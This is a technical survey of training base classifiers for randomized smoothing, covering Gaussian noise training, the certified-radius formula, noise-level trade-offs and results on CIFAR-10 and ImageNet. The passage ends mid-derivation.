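# Training base classifiers for randomized smoothing

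## What randomized smoothing asks of the network underneath

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, into one whose answers provably stay the same under small changes to the input. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common class. A formula then uses how often that class came up to give a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. The formula holds for any network, but whether the distance is large enough to be useful depends on the network, and mostly on its training.

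Randomized smoothing is a response to adversarial perturbations. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a change too small for a person to notice can switch a network's prediction on a test image. In an example from *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network may label a picture of a panda correctly but mislabel a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) repeats the classic worry that a small sticker on a stop sign could make a self-driving car read it as a yield sign.

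Researchers proposed many defenses, and stronger attacks broke most of them. An experiment can show only that a particular attack failed, whereas a certified defense comes with a proof that covers every perturbation up to a stated size, including those found by attacks nobody has invented yet.

The size of a perturbation is measured here by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. This is the straight-line distance between two images, treated as long lists of numbers between 0 and 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 steps (its full range), 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. The radii in this literature are mostly between 0.25 and about 3. A sticker can easily fall outside such a guarantee because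 it greatly changes the few pixels it covers.

### Base, smoothed and soft smoothed classifiers

The base classifier, f, is the trained network. It takes an image and returns one class. The smoothed classifier, g, uses f as a component:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

g adds independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the image x (every color value of every pixel) and returns the class that f gives most often. The noise level, σ, is the standard deviation of that noise, and the standard method uses the same σ for every input.

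The most important quantity from here on is p_A, the probability that f returns g's class on a noisy copy of the input. Papers on training often use p_A for the probability of the true class instead; the two are equal when g is right. An input is easy if f returns its true class on more than half of the noisy copies, and hard if f does so on less than half.

Training needs a third classifier, the soft smoothed classifier, which averages the network's softmax outputs over the noise instead of counting votes as g does. Softmax is a function that turns the network's class scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and f picks the class with the largest. Gradient-based training adjusts a network's weights by following small changes in a loss, but a vote count over a finite sample doesn't change until some noisy copy flips from one class to another. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) explain in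 *MACER* that the exact vote probability is differentiable, but the finite-sample estimate, which is all that a training program can compute, is not. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, therefore trained with the soft version and then certified the vote-counting one.

### The certificate

Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind, using differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one record in a database can affect the output of a randomized computation. Their radius was smaller than it needed to be. Cohen and colleagues found the exact one. If p_A is above one half, g returns the same class at every point closer to x than

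R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: 80% of a bell curve lies below 0.84 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.84. R is the certified radius. At σ = 0.5 the formula gives these values:

| p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
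| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 |

As p_A rises, the radius grows slowly at first and then steeply. Raising p_A from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.42 to the radius, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds nearly as much.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains why noise gives protection. A small perturbation can change the output of the base classifier f arbitrarily, but the smoothed classifier g depends on a whole distribution of points around x, which a small shift cannot change much. The distributions of noisy copies around x and around a slightly shifted x overlap almost entirely.

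The proof turns this into a number by finding the worst case. We know only that f returns class A on a share p_A of the cloud around x. If an attacker shifts the input by some perturbation δ, the worst case is the classifier that fits this description and loses the most of class A when the cloud moves. Cohen and colleagues show, with an argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistical testing, that this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with class A on the near side. Only the distance along δ then matters, so the problem reduces to one bell curve moving toward a boundary that lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x. When the center of the curve reaches the boundary, exactly half of the cloud is still in class A, and with any further shift class A could lose its majority.

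With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.8, a shift of 0.2 lowers the worst-case share to about 0.67, and a shift of 0.42 lowers it to one half. Any other classifier with the same p_A keeps at least that share after the same shift. Because the base classifier could have a flat boundary, nobody can derive a larger radius from p_A and σ alone when there are two classes.

With more than two classes, the requirement on p_A is slightly looser. The full theorem also uses p_B, the probability of the runner-up class, and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). The short formula assumes that the runner-up takes all of the remaining probability. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the short formula never gives a larger radius than the full one, and that the full one can certify some inputs with p_A below one half. Cohen and colleagues chose the short formula because most of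 the remaining probability went to a single runner-up in their experiments, and most later work on training followed them.

Neither version assumes anything about the architecture or size of f, which is the method's main attraction. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) still relies on the same Gaussian certificate and on its working with any base classifier.

### Certifying one input

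Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so certification estimates it by sampling. The usual procedure, from Cohen and colleagues, first runs f on 100 noisy copies of the input and takes the most frequent class as a guess. It then runs f on N = 100,000 fresh copies and counts how often f returns the guessed class. From this count it computes a lower confidence bound on p_A, which exceeds the true value with probability at most α = 0.001. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius that the formula gives for the bound. Otherwise it abstains. N is the certification budget, and α is the failure probability, the maximum chance that a certificate is wrong.

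In most cases, the caution shortens the radius only slightly. A network that returns the guessed class on 99,000 of 100,000 copies gets a bound of about 0.989 instead of 0.99, which shortens the radius by about 0.02 at σ = 0.5. The larger burden is computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for one small image and 110 seconds for one large one on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, say a tight bound still takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. A prediction without a radius takes far less computation, and 100 copies can be enough.

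Sampling also limits the radius. Suppose f returns the same class on all 100,000 copies. The true p_A may be 1, in which case the true radius is infinite, but a p_A of 0.99993 would also produce this result about one time in a thousand. The bound on p_A therefore cannot exceed α^(1/N) = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives the same figure for these settings. The limit is 0.95 at σ = 0.25, 1.9 at σ = 0.5 and 3.8 at σ = 1. Increasing the number of copies from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the limit only from about 3.2σ to 3.8σ, and a limit of 4σ would take more than 200,000 copies.

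This ceiling explains why, in nearly every results table in the field, certified accuracy declines gradually as the radius grows and then drops to zero. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues on small images with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was certifiably correct on 25% of test images at radius 0.75 and on none at radius 1.0. The zero follows from the noise level and the sampling budget, so it is not evidence that an attack would succeed at that radius.

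### Scores and test beds

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Abstentions count as errors. Clean accuracy is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unperturbed test inputs, which equals certified accuracy at radius 0. It is easy to confuse with the base network's accuracy on noise-free images, which can be much higher.

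One classifier often has higher certified accuracy at small radii and another at large ones, so their curves of certified accuracy against r cross. To compare classifiers with a single number, Zhai and colleagues used the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as 0, and equals the area under the curve. For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and there are four test images, three classified correctly with p_A of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.8, and one misclassified. Their radii are 1.16, 0.42, 0.42 and 0, so clean accuracy is 75%, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 25%, and the ACR is 0.50. The first image contributes more than half of that ACR. ACR became the usual score for training methods, although Sun and colleagues have since argued that it rewards gains on easy inputs far too much.

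Experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet recur throughout this report. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel color images in ten classes, and its usual base network is ResNet-110, a residual network with 110 layers. ImageNet contains much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and its usual base network is the 50-layer ResNet-50. Cohen and colleagues chose these pairings, and both Zhai and colleagues and Salman, Yang and colleagues kept them, so many of the published numbers are roughly comparable. Because certification is slow, Cohen and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet images. A difference of one or two percentage points between methods on those ImageNet images therefore amounts to only five or ten images.

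### Why a network trained on clean images fails

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it does not guarantee that p_A is large. With an off-the-shelf network, p_A is usually small, which makes the certificate nearly useless. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun et al., 2020) measured this effect by comparing smoothed standard networks, used without retraining, with smoothed networks trained on Gaussian noise. The table gives the best certified accuracy found at each radius and the clean accuracy of the same smoothed classifier. These results used 10,000 noisy copies per image, and using more would raise the certified accuracy somewhat.

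| Test bed and radius | Clean-trained: clean accuracy | Clean-trained: certified accuracy | Noise-trained: clean accuracy | Noise-trained: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 49% | 32% | 70% | 62% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 12% | 4% | 70% | 52% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 62% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 10% | 7% | 77% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 9% | 3% | 77% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 16% | 0% | 65% | 21% |

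On CIFAR-10, the smoothed version of a standard network is at or near chance (10%) even before any attack. It does better on ImageNet at the smallest radius, probably because large images stay recognizable under more noise, but the advantage is gone by radius 1.0. In 2026, Lin and colleagues found the same sharp drop on both datasets.

The cause is the high dimension of images. Noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 is moderate on any one pixel value, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and the displacements add up. The total length of the noise is close to σ times the square root of the number of coordinates, which is about 28 here, and it almost never falls below 26. For an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, the length is about 194. The perturbations being certified have a length of around 1. So although the Gaussian density is highest at the clean image, practically none of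 the noisy copies land near it.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that at moderately high σ, natural images and their noisy versions occupy virtually disjoint regions of the input space. A network trained only on clean images has therefore been trained on no examples from the noisy region, where smoothing evaluates it. Its training did not determine what it should return there, so its accuracy on clean images does not indicate its accuracy on noisy ones.

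The obvious first remedy is Gaussian training, which means ordinary training on inputs with Gaussian noise added. The noise-trained columns in the table give its results. At radius 1.0, 61% of the ImageNet images and 79% of the CIFAR-10 images still have no certificate for the right class. Cohen and colleagues suspected that a better training scheme was possible. The methods that followed differ considerably in how they work, but they all aim to raise p_A on as many inputs as possible.

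## Training on noisy copies of the data (2018–2019)

Gaussian training is ordinary training with random noise added to each image before it enters the network. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced it to certified defenses in 2018, and Cohen and colleagues reduced it to its simplest form a year later. Most later methods build on it or use it as a baseline.

### From a noise layer to noisy images

PixelDP, the system of Lecuyer and colleagues, adds noise in a layer of the network. This layer can go at the input, after the first layer of weights, or in a small separate network in front of the classifier. The proof covers all three positions because, in differential privacy, computation after the noise is added cannot weaken the guarantee.

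The proof needs noise only at prediction time, but Lecuyer and colleagues found that networks trained without it had a certified accuracy near zero. They therefore added noise during training too, leaving the loss and the optimizer unchanged. Each training example got a single random draw of noise, and the network averaged over many draws only at prediction. They reasoned that a network that gives the true class a high score at many random points around an image also gives it a high average score there, and the certificate depends on how far that average exceeds the averages of the other classes. The noise lengthened a training step on CIFAR-10 from 0.65 seconds to at most 0.66.

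When noise is added inside the network instead of to the image, training can enlarge the weights before the noise layer until the fixed amount of noise is negligible beside the signal. This would lower the training loss but void the guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues prevented this by constraining those weights throughout training, so that a small change to the image could not grow before reaching the noise layer.

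To avoid training a large network from scratch for ImageNet, they put the noise into an autoencoder, a small network trained to reproduce its input, and placed it in front of Inception-v3, an existing ImageNet classifier. They then fine-tuned the classifier for 20,000 steps. Clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%, and certified accuracy was 59% at a radius of 0.09.

Cohen and colleagues dropped the noise layer and added the noise directly to the pixels, at the same noise level σ that they later used for smoothing. One training step runs as follows:

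1. Take a batch of labeled images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and apply the usual random flips and crops.
2. For each image, draw noise from N(0, σ²I) and add it. The label stays the same.
3. Standardize the noisy image: subtract the dataset's mean from each color channel and divide by the channel's standard deviation.
4. Run the network and compute the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax value for the true class.
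5. Adjust the weights by one step of stochastic gradient descent.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because standardizing changes the scale of distances. The standard deviation of a CIFAR-10 color channel is about 0.2, so standardizing stretches distances by a factor of about five. If noise were added after standardization, a σ of 0.5 and a certified radius of 0.5 would each correspond to only about 0.1 on the original pixel scale. Cohen and colleagues made standardization the first layer of the network, so the base classifier takes noisy images on the original pixel scale and the certified radii are in the same units. To make their radii comparable with those of older defenses that standardize first, they had to change their own preprocessing.

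Training the ImageNet network took about three days on four graphics cards. With σ = 0.25, it reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 67% clean accuracy. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defense shown to be feasible on ImageNet.

The jump from a radius of 0.09 to 0.5 came mostly from the new theorem rather than from better training. The ImageNet network of Lecuyer and colleagues also used noise with a standard deviation of about 0.25, and its clean accuracy was almost the same. But their formula, as Cohen and colleagues restate it, cannot give a radius above about 0.57σ, or 0.14 at σ = 0.25, even if every noisy copy gets the same class. With the new theorem, a plain form of noise training was enough to reach the larger radius.

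### Why cross-entropy on noisy copies is a sensible loss

The certificate depends on votes, while the loss in step 4 depends on softmax values. Cohen and colleagues connect the two with a short derivation. Let c be the true class of an image x, let p_A be the probability that f returns c on a noisy copy, and let s(x + ε) be the softmax value that the network gives to c on the copy x + ε. Then

log p_A = log E[1{f(x + ε) = c}] ≈ log E[s(x + ε)] ≥ E[log s(x + ε)]

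Here E is the average over the noise, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The expression on the right is the negative of the cross-entropy loss on noisy copies, so lowering that loss raises a lower bound on something close to log p_A.

Log-probability and certified radius both grow with p_A, but at different rates. Raising p_A from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the log-probability and nothing to the radius, since the true class still loses the vote. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.10 to the log-probability, but at σ = 0.5 it adds 0.52 to the radius. An objective based on log p_A therefore mostly pushes the classifier to improve on hard inputs, including some that may never get a certificate.

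The approximation sign marks where softmax values replace votes. The average softmax value can be lower or higher than p_A. With two classes, if a network gives the true class 0.55 on every noisy copy, the true class wins every vote, so p_A is 1, but the average softmax value is 0.55. If the network gives the true class 0.99 on 40% of the copies and 0.45 on the rest, the average is 0.67 but p_A is 0.4, so the smoothed classifier is wrong. The last expression is therefore a lower bound on the softmax version of the objective, but not on log p_A.

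The final step uses Jensen's inequality: the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The two are equal if the softmax value is the same on every copy, and the gap tends to grow as the value varies more. Suppose the network gives the true class 0.99 on 99 copies and 0.0001 on one. The true class wins the vote 99 to 1, but that one copy contributes about 90% of the cross-entropy that training minimizes.

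Moving the logarithm inside the average also saves computation. One noisy copy of each image then gives an unbiased estimate of the loss, so training needs no more computation than usual. Estimating the logarithm of an average requires several noisy copies of each image at every step.

A different argument gives a guarantee without the approximation. Whenever f misclassifies a noisy copy, the softmax value of the true class is at most one half, so the cross-entropy on that copy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The average cross-entropy over the noise is therefore at least 0.69 × (1 − p_A). An image with an average noisy cross-entropy of 0.1 must have a p_A of at least 0.86, which at σ = 0.5 means a radius of at least 0.53. A low loss on noisy copies therefore guarantees a high p_A, but the argument gives no reason to think that minimizing this loss is the most efficient way to raise p_A.

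### Training at one noise level and smoothing at another

The theorem does not require the training noise to equal the smoothing noise. Cohen and colleagues fixed the smoothing noise at σ = 0.50 and trained base classifiers with other amounts of noise. Certified accuracy was lower whenever the two levels differed, and too little training noise seemed to reduce it more than too much.

Part of the reason is geometric. The noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14 at σ = 0.25, 28 at σ = 0.5, and 55 at σ = 1. A network trained at σ = 0.25 or σ = 1 therefore gets almost no examples at the distance where smoothing with σ = 0.5 evaluates it. This explains why there is a loss in both cases, but not why the losses differ. A plausible explanation for the difference is that heavy noise leaves only coarse features to learn from, and these are still visible under lighter noise. A network trained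 with light noise can rely on finer detail, which heavier noise wipes out.

Cohen and colleagues used matched noise in all their main experiments. As a possible improvement, they suggested training the base classifier to maximize the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy at a chosen radius. Within a year, other researchers proposed training methods aimed at certified robustness. Later theoretical work addressed the more basic question of what noise training does to a classifier and whether it always helps.

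### What noisy training prevents a network from fitting

Ordinary networks can memorize almost anything, including labels assigned at random. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) prove in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* that noise training reduces this ability, which they offer as one reason accuracy drops.

Their model of a noise-trained classifier is a weighted vote. To label a point x, the classifier counts a vote from every training image for that image's own label, weighted by the probability density of the noise that would carry the image to x. Nearer images therefore have larger weights. This is a reasonable idealization because the vote gives the best possible classifier for noisy copies of that training set, and a perfectly flexible network with unlimited training would learn it.

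The theorem assumes at least three training images and a family of classifiers that can fit every possible labeling of them. Under these assumptions, noise training can reproduce every labeling when the noise level is below a threshold, but cannot reproduce some labelings above it. The threshold depends on the training images and on the shape of the noise.

The proof uses the labeling that is hardest to preserve, in which one image has a different label from all the others. At that image's location, its own label gets a weight equal to the noise density at distance zero. Each of the other images adds a smaller weight to the opposing label, and these weights grow relative to the first as the noise spreads out. Once their sum is larger, the classifier mislabels the odd image. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with nine points in a plane, one labeled −1 and eight labeled +1, and noise spread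 evenly over a disc. At a disc radius of 1/8, the noise around each point doesn't reach any other point, and the classifier labels all nine correctly. At a radius of 2, it no longer labels the odd point correctly.

Because the restriction leaves a smaller set of possible classifiers, choosing one reliably takes fewer training examples, so test accuracy should be closer to training accuracy. Whether this benefit outweighs the lost flexibility depends on whether the remaining classifiers include one that matches the true labels. Noise training loses little by being unable to fit a lone exception when images of a class lie close together, but it may misclassify a correctly labeled image that sits among images of another class.

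The experiments are consistent with this. Gao and colleagues trained networks at increasing noise levels on CIFAR-10, MNIST handwritten digits and German traffic signs, and used the ImageNet networks from Cohen and colleagues. In each case, as the noise grew, clean accuracy fell and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed. Accuracy under attack rose up to some noise level and then fell. Networks trained with noise but not smoothed often resisted attack about as well as the smoothed classifiers, especially at low noise levels, but their resistance had no certificate.

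In another experiment, the researchers isolated memorization by replacing every MNIST label with a random digit and repeating the training 30 times. Test accuracy was about 10% throughout because the labels carried no information. Without noise, the network fitted 100% of the random training labels, but it fitted fewer as the training noise increased.

The theorem does not give the threshold for any real dataset, and it could be high. By the inequality in the proof, an image with 50,000 opposing images all at a distance of 10 would keep its label until σ reached about 2.1. At the usual noise levels of 0.25 to 1, outvoting should matter mainly where training images lie much closer together. Much of the accuracy loss of smoothed classifiers in practice may have simpler causes, such as the loss of detail to noise and the limited capacity of real networks.

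### Data on which noise training hurts

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, ask whether noise training always improves the smoothed classifier. They prove that it does not. Their analysis separates two quantities that Cohen and colleagues set equal: the training noise α and the smoothing noise β. It compares them through the excess risk,

Δ(α, β) = (clean error after training with α and smoothing with β) − (clean error after training without noise and not smoothing)

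Noise training helps at a given β if some positive α makes Δ(α, β) smaller than Δ(0, β).

The task has two classes, 0 and 1, and a bounded input space. The main theorems assume perfect learning, meaning that training always produces the best possible classifier for its data, noisy or clean. The results concern only clean error, so they do not directly cover certified accuracy at larger radii, although an input misclassified at radius 0 cannot have a useful certificate.

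What decides the matter is how far apart the separate regions of class 1 lie, which Pal and Sulam call the interference distance. Their first theorem uses noise spread evenly over a ball, with radius α in training and β in smoothing. It states that there is a family of data distributions, with class-1 regions farther apart than both radii, for which

Δ(0, β) < Δ(α, β) for every positive α and β below the interference distance.

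For these distributions, any amount of training noise in that range makes the smoothed classifier worse.

The reason is that noise shrinks isolated regions. Suppose inputs lie on a line, and those between 0 and 2 belong to class 1 with probability 0.75, while all others belong to class 0. Without noise, the best classifier returns 1 on the whole interval. If training adds noise spread evenly between −0.6 and 0.6, two thirds of the window around the point 0.2 lies inside the interval, so the average probability of class 1 there is 0.75 × 2/3, exactly one half. Closer to the edge, the average is lower and the classifier returns 0, so the region shrinks to the stretch from 0.2 to 1.8. In two or more dimensions, where the regions in the proof are round, smoothing then shrinks them again, so training with noise only adds to the loss that smoothing already causes.

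A more general theorem drops the assumption of round regions and gives an upper limit on the excess risk Δ(α, β) for any distribution on a bounded space. The limit rises with both α and β, so no one can guarantee a benefit from noise training without further assumptions about the data. The theorem does not show that noise training hurts in general, since the true excess risk may be far below the limit. The limit is tight for the family with isolated regions.

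The third theorem shows that for some distributions with a small interference distance, some positive α gives a lower error than α = 0. Pal and Sulam explain it with an example on a line. Suppose class 1 occupies two intervals of length 0.2 with a gap of 0.04 between them. Class 0 fills the gap and everything outside, and most inputs fall on the two intervals. The smoothing noise spreads evenly over a window 0.84 wide. Even a window that covers both intervals contains only 0.40 of class 1, which is 48% of the vote, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0 everywhere and gets both intervals wrong.

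When the base classifier is trained with noise from a window 0.1 wide, at least 0.06 of the window around every point in the gap belongs to class 1 and at most 0.04 to class 0, so the classifier labels the gap as class 1 too. Class 1 now covers an unbroken stretch of 0.44, or up to 52% of the vote, and the smoothed classifier gets both intervals right and only the gap wrong. If the gap were wider than 0.05, half the width of the training noise, the noise would no longer fill it and the benefit would disappear.

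Pal and Sulam tested the theory on artificial data made up of discs of radius 10, scattered over a square with sides of 100 and kept a minimum distance apart. When that distance was 3, training noise did not help at any smoothing level they tried. When it was smaller, training noise began to help as the smoothing noise grew.

Pal and Sulam then trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with finely spaced values of α between 0 and 1 and smoothed each one with different values of β. Some training noise was always better than none, and the best α was not always equal to β. This may still be consistent with the finding of Cohen and colleagues that mismatched noise lowers certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy at a single smoothing level, whereas Pal and Sulam measured clean error over a fine grid, and a moderate mismatch could lower clean error without raising certified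 accuracy.

From the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results, Pal and Sulam conjecture that natural images have a small interference distance. The evidence for this is weak because their model assumes perfect learning, which removes the most obvious reason for noise training. Under this assumption, a classifier trained on clean data assigns the right class everywhere, even at points far from any clean image. A real network does not, so noise training would help it whatever the interference distance. Pal and Sulam do extend some results to imperfect learning by adding the share of inputs on which the learned classifier differs from the ideal one. For a real network on noisy images, that share could be the largest part of the error.

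Their formula for the noise-trained classifier also simplifies by averaging the class probabilities around a point with weights that depend only on the noise. This is exact if inputs are spread evenly around that point. Otherwise, a noisy input is more likely to have come from where inputs are common, and a well-trained network would account for this. Natural images are very unevenly spread, so the formula may poorly describe networks trained on them. Neither objection affects the proof that noise training can hurt, because the proof only has to show that it hurts on some distributions.

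Pal and Sulam know of no efficient way to determine the interference distance of a real dataset, so practitioners can't use the theory as a test before training a network. They advise tuning the training noise separately instead of copying the smoothing noise by default.

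## How the noise level trades clean accuracy for radius (2019–2021)

Most work on training uses the same noise level for training and smoothing, so the practitioner chooses a single σ. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so doubling σ doubles the radius if p_A stays fixed. But p_A usually falls as σ rises, because heavier noise hides more of the image and the base classifier gets fewer noisy copies right.

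### What a given radius requires

An image gets a certified radius of at least r only if p_A is at least Φ(r/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. For a radius of 0.5, p_A must reach 0.977 at σ = 0.25, 0.841 at σ = 0.5 and 0.691 at σ = 1. At σ = 0.12 it must reach 0.99998. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, so no image can get this radius at σ = 0.12.

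Suppose the base classifier trained at σ = 0.25 labels 95% of an image's noisy copies correctly. The certified radius is 0.41, which is short of the target. If a second network, trained and smoothed at σ = 0.5, labels 88% correctly, the radius is 0.59, which meets the target. If it labels only 75% correctly, the radius is 0.34, which is smaller than the radius at σ = 0.25.

The general condition comes from the derivative of the radius, which *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization* (2023) writes out:

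dR/dσ = Φ⁻¹(p_A) + σ · dΦ⁻¹(p_A)/dσ

The second term is negative when noise lowers p_A. For a small increase in σ, the radius grows as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by a smaller percentage than σ rises. When σ doubles, Φ⁻¹(p_A) must keep more than half of its value for the radius to grow. An image's p_A can then fall from 0.99 to 0.88, or from 0.8 to 0.66, before its radius shrinks.

For a two-class classifier with a flat boundary, the two effects cancel exactly. If the image lies at distance D from the boundary, p_A is Φ(D/σ), and Cohen and colleagues prove that the formula gives a radius of D for every σ. More noise then helps only by raising the maximum radius that sampling can certify. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, plot this for an image at distance 1. With 100,000 noisy copies, the maximum is about 0.46 at σ = 0.12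 and 0.95 at σ = 0.25, and above roughly σ = 0.26 it no longer limits the radius. Real networks have curved boundaries that change when the network is retrained at another noise level, so the best σ can only be found by measurement.

### The measured trade-off

Cohen and colleagues trained and smoothed a separate network at each noise level. The tables give certified accuracy in percent, with the best value at each radius in bold. The radius 0 column gives clean accuracy.

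CIFAR-10:

| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | **83** | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | **61** | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | **43** | **32** | **22** | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | **22** | **17** | **14** |

ImageNet:

| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | **67** | **49** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
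| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | **37** | **29** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | **19** | **15** | **12** |

A summary table in the same paper gives σ = 0.5 as the noise level for the 19% at radius 2.0. This must be an error, since the largest certifiable radius at that noise level is 1.9.

The column for radius 0.5 shows the worked example in practice. On CIFAR-10, 42% of images meet the requirement of 0.977 at σ = 0.25, and 43% meet the requirement of 0.841 at σ = 0.5, so the lower requirement barely makes up for the damage done by the extra noise. At σ = 1.0, the requirement drops to 0.691, but that isn't enough to make up for the damage, and the share falls to 34%. On ImageNet, the lowest of the three noise levels is the best at this radius.

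Classifiers trained with less noise start with higher accuracy but lose it faster as the radius grows. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy falls 35 points between radius 0 and radius 0.5 at σ = 0.25, and 13 points at σ = 1. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) shows where the certified-accuracy curves cross on ImageNet, using 1,000 images and networks with nearly the same clean accuracies. At radius 0.5, σ = 0.25 leads σ = 0.5 by 50.3% to 48.6%. At radius 0.75 it trails by 38.9% to 42.3%, although this is still well below the largest radius it can certify. At radius 1.5, σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 are almost level, at 27.0% and 26.8%.

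### Choosing σ for a target radius

A practitioner with a target radius r can start from the smallest noise level that could certify it, which is r/3.8 when N is 100,000, or about 0.13 for r = 0.5. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) sets its noise levels this way. At this minimum, only images with a unanimous vote get the certificate, so the best σ is usually well above it. In the tables of Cohen and colleagues, the best σ is between half the radius and the whole radius on CIFAR-10, and between a third and half of the radius on ImageNet. These ranges are rough because the tables cover only three or four noise levels.

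The next step is to train a few networks in that range, certify some held-out images with each, and compare certified accuracy at r. This is slow on ImageNet. At the speeds Cohen and colleagues report, training each network takes about three days and certifying 500 images takes another 15 hours.

On CIFAR-10, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 increases certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by one point but lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. Few applications would justify that trade unless larger radii also matter.

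The bold values in each table come from different classifiers, and none has both 83% clean accuracy and 22% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still calls this trade-off fundamental and tries to ease it by varying the noise level for each input.

### Where the clean accuracy goes

Part of the accuracy loss is unavoidable because noise removes detail that distinguishes one class from another. Averaging over widely spread noisy inputs also smooths away fine structure in the base classifier's boundaries. Gao and colleagues found a limit on what a noise-trained network can fit, which may also contribute.

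A large part of the reported loss in clean accuracy comes from abstentions, where the certification procedure could not establish a majority for any class. Súkeník and colleagues separated abstentions from wrong answers for Cohen and colleagues' classifiers. The accuracies they report differ slightly from those in the CIFAR-10 table.

| σ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
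| 0.25 | 74.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| 0.50 | 65.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| 1.00 | 47.2% | 29.0% | 23.8% |

Accuracy falls by 34 points from the lowest noise level to the highest, and abstentions account for 25 of them. With ten classes, heavy noise often spreads the votes so widely that the leading class gets less than half, say 40%. The smoothed classifier as defined would return that class, but the certification procedure abstains.

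Súkeník and colleagues suggest remedying this by either bounding the runner-up's probability separately or drawing more copies for the classification decision. A user who needs only a prediction can compare the top two classes directly, without requiring a majority. The clean accuracies in the tables therefore understate how often the smoothed classifier's top class is right. The breakdown does not show by how much, because some of the abstentions would have been wrong answers.

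### Why larger images tolerate more noise

The same σ does less damage to a larger picture. Cohen and colleagues show a photograph of a hummingbird at two sizes, both with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognize at 224 by 224 pixels but not at 56 by 56. A viewer unconsciously averages over neighboring pixels, which cancels independent noise.

They turn this into a proof. Take a smoothed classifier for small images with noise level σ, and build one for images with twice the side length as follows:

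1. Add noise with standard deviation 2σ to the large image.
2. Replace each two-by-two block of pixels with its average, which gives an image of the small size.
3. Run the small-image base classifier on the result.

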